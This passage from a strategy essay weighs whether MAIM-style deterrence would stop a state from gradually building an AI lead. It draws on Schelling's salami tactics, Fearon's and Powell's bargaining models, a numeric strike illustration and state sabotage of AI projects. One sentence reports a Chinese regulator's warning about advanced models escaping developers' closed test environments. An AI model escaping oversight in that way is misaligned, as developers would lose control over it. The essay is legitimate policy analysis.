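Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if all other communication fails, a state can still learn from early, mild sabotage that it has crossed a line. This works only if the state recognizes the sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues observe in the MAIM paper that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which provides cover for many cyberattacks. An attack mistaken for a bug may slow a project down, but its owner won't learn from it where the line is. To send a warning, the attacker would have to make the damage conspicuous or claim responsibility, and so give up some of the secrecy that made covert sabotage attractive.

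### An earlier line at chips or computing power

MIRI would instead draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power that frontier AI requires. Either would be easier to monitor than how autonomous a company's research is. Hendrycks and colleagues say satellites can easily detect undeclared data centers. They answer Arnold's doubts about such measures by citing a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its performance on standard benchmarks. Hendrycks and Khoja are also open to earlier lines if a recursion proves too close to superintelligence, and they expect inspections to make those lines enforceable.

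A limit on computing power would still allow small steps because, by Cotra's reasoning, better algorithms can substitute for more chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient, a permitted data center could do what previously required one three times as large. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit and could disagree each time. Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might learn to distribute their computing or hide data centers underground.

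The main drawback of an early line is that it would also cover ordinary, useful AI. MIRI accepts that its regime would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the purpose would be to prevent the development of such systems altogether. This breadth helps against the stronger version of the objection, because a state that wanted to dominate with AI short of superintelligence would need a great many chips. A limit on chips would therefore restrain it even if a ban on recursion would not.

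But rivals would then be threatening data centers that run everyday services, and Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency to protect those data centers from sabotage. A line at chip manufacturing would also conflict with their advice that states make their own chips, because a state that followed the advice would cross the line and risk sabotage.

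## Would a rival act before its position was lost?

The third premise holds only if a rival prefers waiting to acting right up until its position is lost. Strategists studied this problem long before AI, mostly in relation to territory.

### Salami tactics and their limits

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling compares salami tactics to a child who has been told to stay out of the water. The child puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades about, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The name comes from politics. Richard Maass's study *Salami Tactics* (2021) reports that the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi boasted in the late 1940s that he had induced his rivals to slice away ever larger parts of their own party.

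Schelling thinks salami tactics work because commitments are vague in their details. No country goes to war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, and if the trespasses grow gradually, no single one seems to call for war. But he says the tactics sometimes fail. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba for a long time, apparently unaware that the United States would tolerate only so much. A state can also discourage small trespasses by occasionally overreacting to one, which Schelling likens to setting a booby trap at random.

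He also distinguishes deterrence, which keeps an adversary from starting something, from "compellence", which makes it do something, such as stop. Compellence is harder because the threatening state usually has to move first and keep up the pressure until the other side gives way. It therefore needs a kind of pressure it can bear for that long. Stopping a state from gradually building an AI lead would take compellence, because that state is already training models and building data centers.

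This counts against a large strike, but less against mild sabotage, which a state could keep up for years. Schelling's own examples include slow pressure that gives the target no good moment to retaliate. In June 1945, French troops occupied an Italian valley against Allied wishes, and President Truman cut off the French army's supplies until they withdrew. A state falling behind in AI can also act in small steps.

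### Why sudden shifts are more dangerous than slow ones

War is costly, so two rational states should almost always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues that one reason they sometimes fail is that a rising state cannot credibly promise how it will act once it is stronger. Its rival may therefore fight while the rival still has a good chance of winning. On this account, unequal growth leads to preventive war only when the rising state cannot make such a promise.

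*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies this argument to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops it. Delaney considers whether the United States might promise to make its AI models refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and block attempts to build models without that rule. He suspects the country would be unwilling to accept such strict limits.

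A rival may not act if power shifts slowly. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) models two states that divide territory over many rounds. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. The territory each state holds after one round determines its chance of winning a war in the next. If small gains in territory bring only small gains in strength, war never breaks out, because in each round one state takes only as much as the other will give up without fighting.

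In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the territory. Each slice is then c(1 − δ)², where c is the harm war would do to the state losing territory, measured in rounds of controlling all the territory, and δ is the value that state places on the next round compared with the present one. If c is 2 and δ is 0.9, each slice is 2 percent of the territory, and a state that starts with half of it loses everything in 25 rounds. A more patient state, with δ at 0.95, gives up only 0.5 percent at a time and lasts 100 rounds.

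The losing state in this model foresees every later slice. It still gives way because its only alternative is a war that might destroy it, which would be no better than conceding. MAIM's defenders believe that a state falling behind in AI has another option, sabotage, which would harm it much less than a war would. If they are right, that state need not concede so much.

How far the process goes depends on how strongly resources affect the odds of winning. The concessions usually lead to a stable balance if a small gain in territory improves the odds only slightly, but the smaller state nearly disappears if it improves them greatly. Nuclear weapons make the odds much less sensitive to resources. In a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Fearon notes that North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population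 and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He does not think advanced AI is likely enough to upset the balance of power to warrant preemptive attacks.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed rival could sensibly choose not to act against a lead that grows slowly. This would support the third premise but weaken the first, because the rival's reason for waiting would be that the lead was not decisive.

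Fearon's model does produce war when one side's strength jumps, as when taking land across a river or mountain range brings a sudden military advantage. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces preventive war and preemptive attack to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. A declining state fights if it would lose more by waiting than the two sides together would save by avoiding war. Roughly, if war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the state fights only if it would otherwise lose more than a fifth before the next chance to bargain.

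An intelligence recursion might shift power that quickly, but an economic lead that widens by 4 percent a year would not. Fearon's and Powell's models therefore suggest that rivals would resist a recursion and tolerate a slowly growing lead, much as the objection predicts.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rival would lose 100 if the leader came to dominate it, and that this loss would come in 25 steps of 4. The rival would lose 20 by launching a strike that ends the process. If it considers only the next step, it compares 4 with 20 and never strikes, so it eventually loses 100.

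A forward-looking rival also considers where the steps are leading. After k steps, it estimates a probability of 0.10 + 0.03k that the process will run to the end. It multiplies this probability by what it still has to lose, 100 − 4k, and strikes if the result exceeds the loss from striking.

| Steps so far | Probability of running to the end | Left to lose | Expected further loss | Cost of a strike, if it rises by 0.5 a step |
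|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 100 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 80 | 20.0 | 22.5 |
| 6 | 0.28 | 76 | 21.3 | 23.0 |
| 11 | 0.43 | 56 | 24.1 | 25.5 |
| 16 | 0.58 | 36 | 20.9 | 28.0 |
| 17 | 0.61 | 32 | 19.5 | 28.5 |

If the cost of striking stays at 20, the rival breaks even at step 5 and first strikes at step 6, when it has lost 24. It could wait for better evidence until step 16, after which it has too little left to justify a strike. If the cost rises by 0.5 each step, the rival never strikes.

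The rival also doesn't strike if it learns slowly or if a strike is unreliable. If the probability rises by only 0.02 a step, the expected loss peaks at 18 after ten steps. If a strike ends the process only four times in five, its expected benefit peaks at about 19.

Mild sabotage makes the largest difference. If the rival loses 3 each time it uses sabotage but undoes one step, it gains every time, even if it considers only the next step. It gains on average as long as the sabotage works more than three times in four. A persistent leader could still make the rival's losses add up, since it would lose 21 over seven rounds of sabotage, slightly more than it would lose from a single strike.

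The objection succeeds only if the rival is shortsighted, slow to learn, or facing strikes that are unreliable or have growing downsides. The rival must also lack a low-risk, inexpensive form of sabotage that works. The leader can help create some of these conditions. Maass finds that salami tactics are more attractive when retaliation would be damaging, when the victim is unlikely to reverse the gains, and when the aggressor can calm fears of further predation. In the illustration, a leader that calmed those fears would lower the rival's estimate of how likely the process is to run to the end.

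Some of these conditions may already hold between the United States and China. Delaney notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than influential Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, which could make China slow to recognize a threat. He also notes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so an attack on it might look more escalatory than the attacker intended. As more of the economy comes to depend on AI, the consequences of a strike would probably become more serious.

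### Would sabotage work?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them. Developers monitor training closely and can go back to a saved copy if they find damage. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of its potential targets. AI hardware varies in design and has many operators, who could switch off the power before an attack spread far.

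MIRI's essay also draws on two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but sabotage, and even physical strikes, never stopped AI development in the games the essay's author had seen. The essay acknowledges that this is a small sample.

Delaying a state's AI progress through sabotage may not be enough to stop it if it expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance. A delay could be enough against a slow lead, because it gives the rival time to catch up. Finding something to sabotage is the harder problem, since spoiling one training run will do little to reduce a lead that comes from thousands of companies using AI well.

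Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that halts its AI program loses about as much as one whose program is wrecked. They also think that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. If AI's advantages arrive gradually, the leader has even more reason to continue, since it benefits from each step before any attack comes.

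Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if the leader keeps racing, because protecting its projects would still take resources from its research. As rivals escalated step by step, they would also learn about the leader's intentions. If the leader hardened its data centers and refused to negotiate despite early sabotage, rivals would have ample evidence of hostility and could justify stronger measures.

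The first reply applies to a slow lead as well as a fast one, because any diversion of money narrows the gap. The second is weaker, since a state may harden its data centers for defensive reasons. Mazarr recommends hardening and dispersing American AI infrastructure to make war less likely. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want a more resilient AI industry to deter conflict. A rival might mistake a government that followed this advice for one preparing a bid for dominance. Hardening would also make sabotage less likely to work just as the rival became convinced it was necessary.

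Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that governments would not be slow to see the danger. In their view, it takes little to prompt intelligence services to spy on a rival's AI projects or military cyber units to prepare attacks on data centers. This makes early preparation likely, and a state that already has access to a rival's systems can sabotage them easily. But political leaders would still have to decide whether to use that access and consider the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

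Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will fear disempowerment and, if it does, a 60 percent chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months. The 60 percent reflects both China's willingness to attack and the effectiveness of its sabotage. Multiplying the two estimates gives a 42 percent chance of effective sabotage. His overall estimate is lower, about 25 percent, because the United States might not back down.

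A slow lead should alarm China less. If, for illustration, the 70 percent estimate fell to 30 percent and the others stayed the same, the combined estimate would be about 11 percent. But Delaney treats his estimates as largely independent, although he acknowledges that China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to escalate.

### The record of preventive action

Mowshowitz observes that states have rarely struck first, even when it would have made strategic sense. North Korea gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons, and it was right. He considers superintelligence a much less clear threat than a nuclear bomb, so governments could even more easily convince themselves that nothing decisive was happening.

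In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller also expects deterrence to prevent most large attacks, because leaders tend to avoid wars they know to be very risky. But he notes that desperation has sometimes overridden this caution, as in Japan in 1941. The decision to attack would depend on what leaders believe about a rival's AI, whether or not they are right. He adds that China might not want to attack, and could instead let the United States develop advanced AI first, steal the results, and put them to better use.

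Iran is a better precedent for action against a slow advance. Its nuclear program progressed gradually, and its adversaries sabotaged it before it produced a weapon. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them. North Korea could threaten Seoul with conventional missiles even before it had a nuclear arsenal. These cases therefore make covert sabotage between great powers more plausible than open strikes.

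### What states had done by late 2026

In April 2025, MIRI asked why states were not already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to hold back one another's AI. Mazarr later wrote that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to be thinking in MAIM's terms. In his account, American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay ahead, and Chinese officials saw no moment of profound disadvantage approaching.

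The American and Chinese governments both published formal statements on AI in July 2025. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the American plan, which calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that preventive war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to dominate its rivals. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in several critical areas and would gain by slowing everyone else down. If so, arms-control diplomacy could give China a cheap, legal substitute for sabotage.

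By September 2026, Chinese officials sounded more worried. According to the political scientist Seva Gunitsky's *We're all going to die?* (2026), the minister of state security wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure, and China's internet regulator warned about advanced models escaping the closed environments where developers test them.

These warnings suggest that Beijing takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously. They are little evidence of how it would respond if the United States pulled ahead gradually, because they are about risks to infrastructure and about models escaping their developers' control. Neither warning, as Gunitsky reports it, is a threat to sabotage American projects.

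Export controls are the clearest case of one state holding back another's AI, but the state imposing them is the one that is ahead. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips for years. Like Truman's supply cutoff, the restrictions have applied steady pressure without starting a war. China has mostly responded by copying, improving its own models and making more of its own chips.

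China's restraint so far is weak evidence for the third premise. Its models are only months behind, so it has not yet had to choose between a strike and a growing, possibly permanent disadvantage. A successful campaign of covert sabotage also might not become public, since the victim might blame the damage on ordinary faults.
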